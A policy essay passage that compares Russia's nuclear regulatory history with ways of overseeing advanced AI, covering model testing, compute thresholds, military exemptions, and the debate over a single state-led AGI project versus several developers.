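Nuclear regulation depends on physical things that are hard to move or hide. A reactor stays where it is for decades, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, and monitoring stations across Europe detected the ruthenium cloud at harmless concentrations. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy without the original going missing, and a dangerous one gives off nothing a neighbouring country can measure. The data centres used for training are large and fixed, so inspectors could watch them, but a finished model can run elsewhere.

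AI is easier to check in other ways. Nobody outside Mayak could take a sample at the site, but anyone with an account can test a public AI model, and thousands of people will try to break it in its first week. Amazon's report about Anthropic's model was one such check. Such checks work only after release and only for models the public can use, so an army's private version would not get them.

Speed is another difference. Under Russia's 1997 licensing decree, the administrative steps alone could take 65 days, while the American framework provides for up to 30 days of access in total. AI developers release new models every few months and change existing ones in between, so a model might be out of date by the time it passed a review on the nuclear timetable. Resident evaluators suit AI better than long paperwork reviews because they can follow a model while the company is still training it.

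Regulators also disagree much less about what makes a reactor safe. They can measure pressure, temperature and radiation dose against limits that engineers have refined over decades. Experts still disagree about which AI models should be reviewed at all. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* discusses selecting models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure in advance. But a developer can stay just under the threshold, or make a model much more capable after training with little extra computing. The article therefore recommends using the threshold only as a first screen, together with tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and the authority to change the criteria.

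This weakens the case for copying a nuclear regulator, because a body that issued detailed rules in 2026 could force developers to spend their time on tests that would soon be useless. But it strengthens the case for separating the promotion and safety roles, because vague standards give an interested party more room to interpret them. A plant manager cannot easily argue that a pressure reading is a matter of opinion, but the director general in the example could argue that about a model that finished saving a file.

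The biggest difficulty in applying the Russian case to AI is separating military from civilian use. Russia could bar its civilian nuclear inspectors from submarine bases and still let them oversee power plants, because the sites and reactors were separate. Disputes arose mainly over things that fell between the two, such as fuel casks and shipyards. Nearly all AI could fall there, since the same model can write letters for a tax office and analyse targets for an army. In mid-2026 Putin praised home-grown models as suitable for both government and defence, according to a report carried by Euronext. Russia's voluntary AI ethics code covers only civil development.

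If a military exemption applied to the whole model, a single defence contract could remove a champion's main product from civilian oversight. An exemption for particular uses would be safer, because the civilian tester would still examine the shared model while the army kept its own data, prompts and modifications secret. Officials would still argue about how much the modifications changed it, but the tester would have seen most of the model.

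### One state-led project or several?

Some writers want a government to bring its country's most advanced AI work into one project. Most have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would and should become closely involved by about 2027 or 2028. He thought that private start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a secure national project could build a lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. He also trusted a government's chain of command and constitutional checks more than the judgement of a few company executives.

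The point about executives is serious, because voters did not choose the heads of AI companies and cannot remove them. Aschenbrenner's critics should also accept the practical argument that one project is easier to inspect than five. Inspectors and foreign reviewers at Russia's civil nuclear power plants deal with only one operator.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that China would notice the project, fear a permanent disadvantage, and either race harder or sabotage it. Their objection is about relations between states, so it would apply even to a project with excellent safety inspectors.

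In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, though they stressed how unsure they were. They agreed that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, the government could regulate several companies instead, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. A single project could probably afford better security, but it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew very large there would be more people and buildings to protect.

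Concentration of power was the deciding issue for Hadshar and Davidson. If a single project had no rivals, fewer people would have both the technical knowledge and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would also be closer to the government, since there is only one President to deal with. They accepted that a government could design a single project with checks and balances, but thought it could easily drop them later, whereas competitors would be harder to abolish.

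The Russian record supports them on this last point. Presidents and governments repeatedly gave the nuclear regulator powers and took them away. They restored some powers after 2010, so such changes are not always for the worse, but the regulator could not prevent any of them.

Russia also gives a reason to doubt that a monopoly removes the pressure to hurry. Minatom had no domestic rival, but because it was short of money, it still wanted to extend the lives of old reactors for about a third of what Gosatomnadzor thought safe operation would cost. Rosatom has export customers waiting for electricity. A single AI project would have its own deadlines, whether from a president, an army or fear of China. The benefit Aschenbrenner expects from a lead depends on whether the people in charge would use the lead to slow down.

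To protect its models from spies, a project must restrict who can see them, which also keeps out journalists, academics and most independent testers. After the 2019 explosion near Nyonoksa, the public learned of Rosatom's involvement from Rosatom itself. A government could preserve some independent scrutiny by clearing a separate group of inspectors to see everything, as Russia could have done at its submarine bases.

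Having several private developers doesn't guarantee safety either. They may race each other, and a government that wants them to win may not scrutinize them closely. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against concentrating AI in one project, concedes that scattered development may make it harder to keep safety standards high. The best argument for having several developers is that engineers who leave one can talk about what they saw and work for another, whereas most engineers who leave Rosatom would have to return to it to work in Russia's civil nuclear industry again.

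A third possibility is a project that several countries run together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, it would be preferable for governments rather than companies to lead it, with a coalition of democracies in charge under a temporary arrangement. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adds that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

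Countries that contribute chips, money or electricity to a joint AI project might supply the outside check that Russia mostly lacked. They could insist on a separate tester, much as European aid programmes insisted on a role for Gosatomnadzor. Their influence would last only as long as the project needed their contributions, so it would be wise to write the tester's powers into a treaty at the start.
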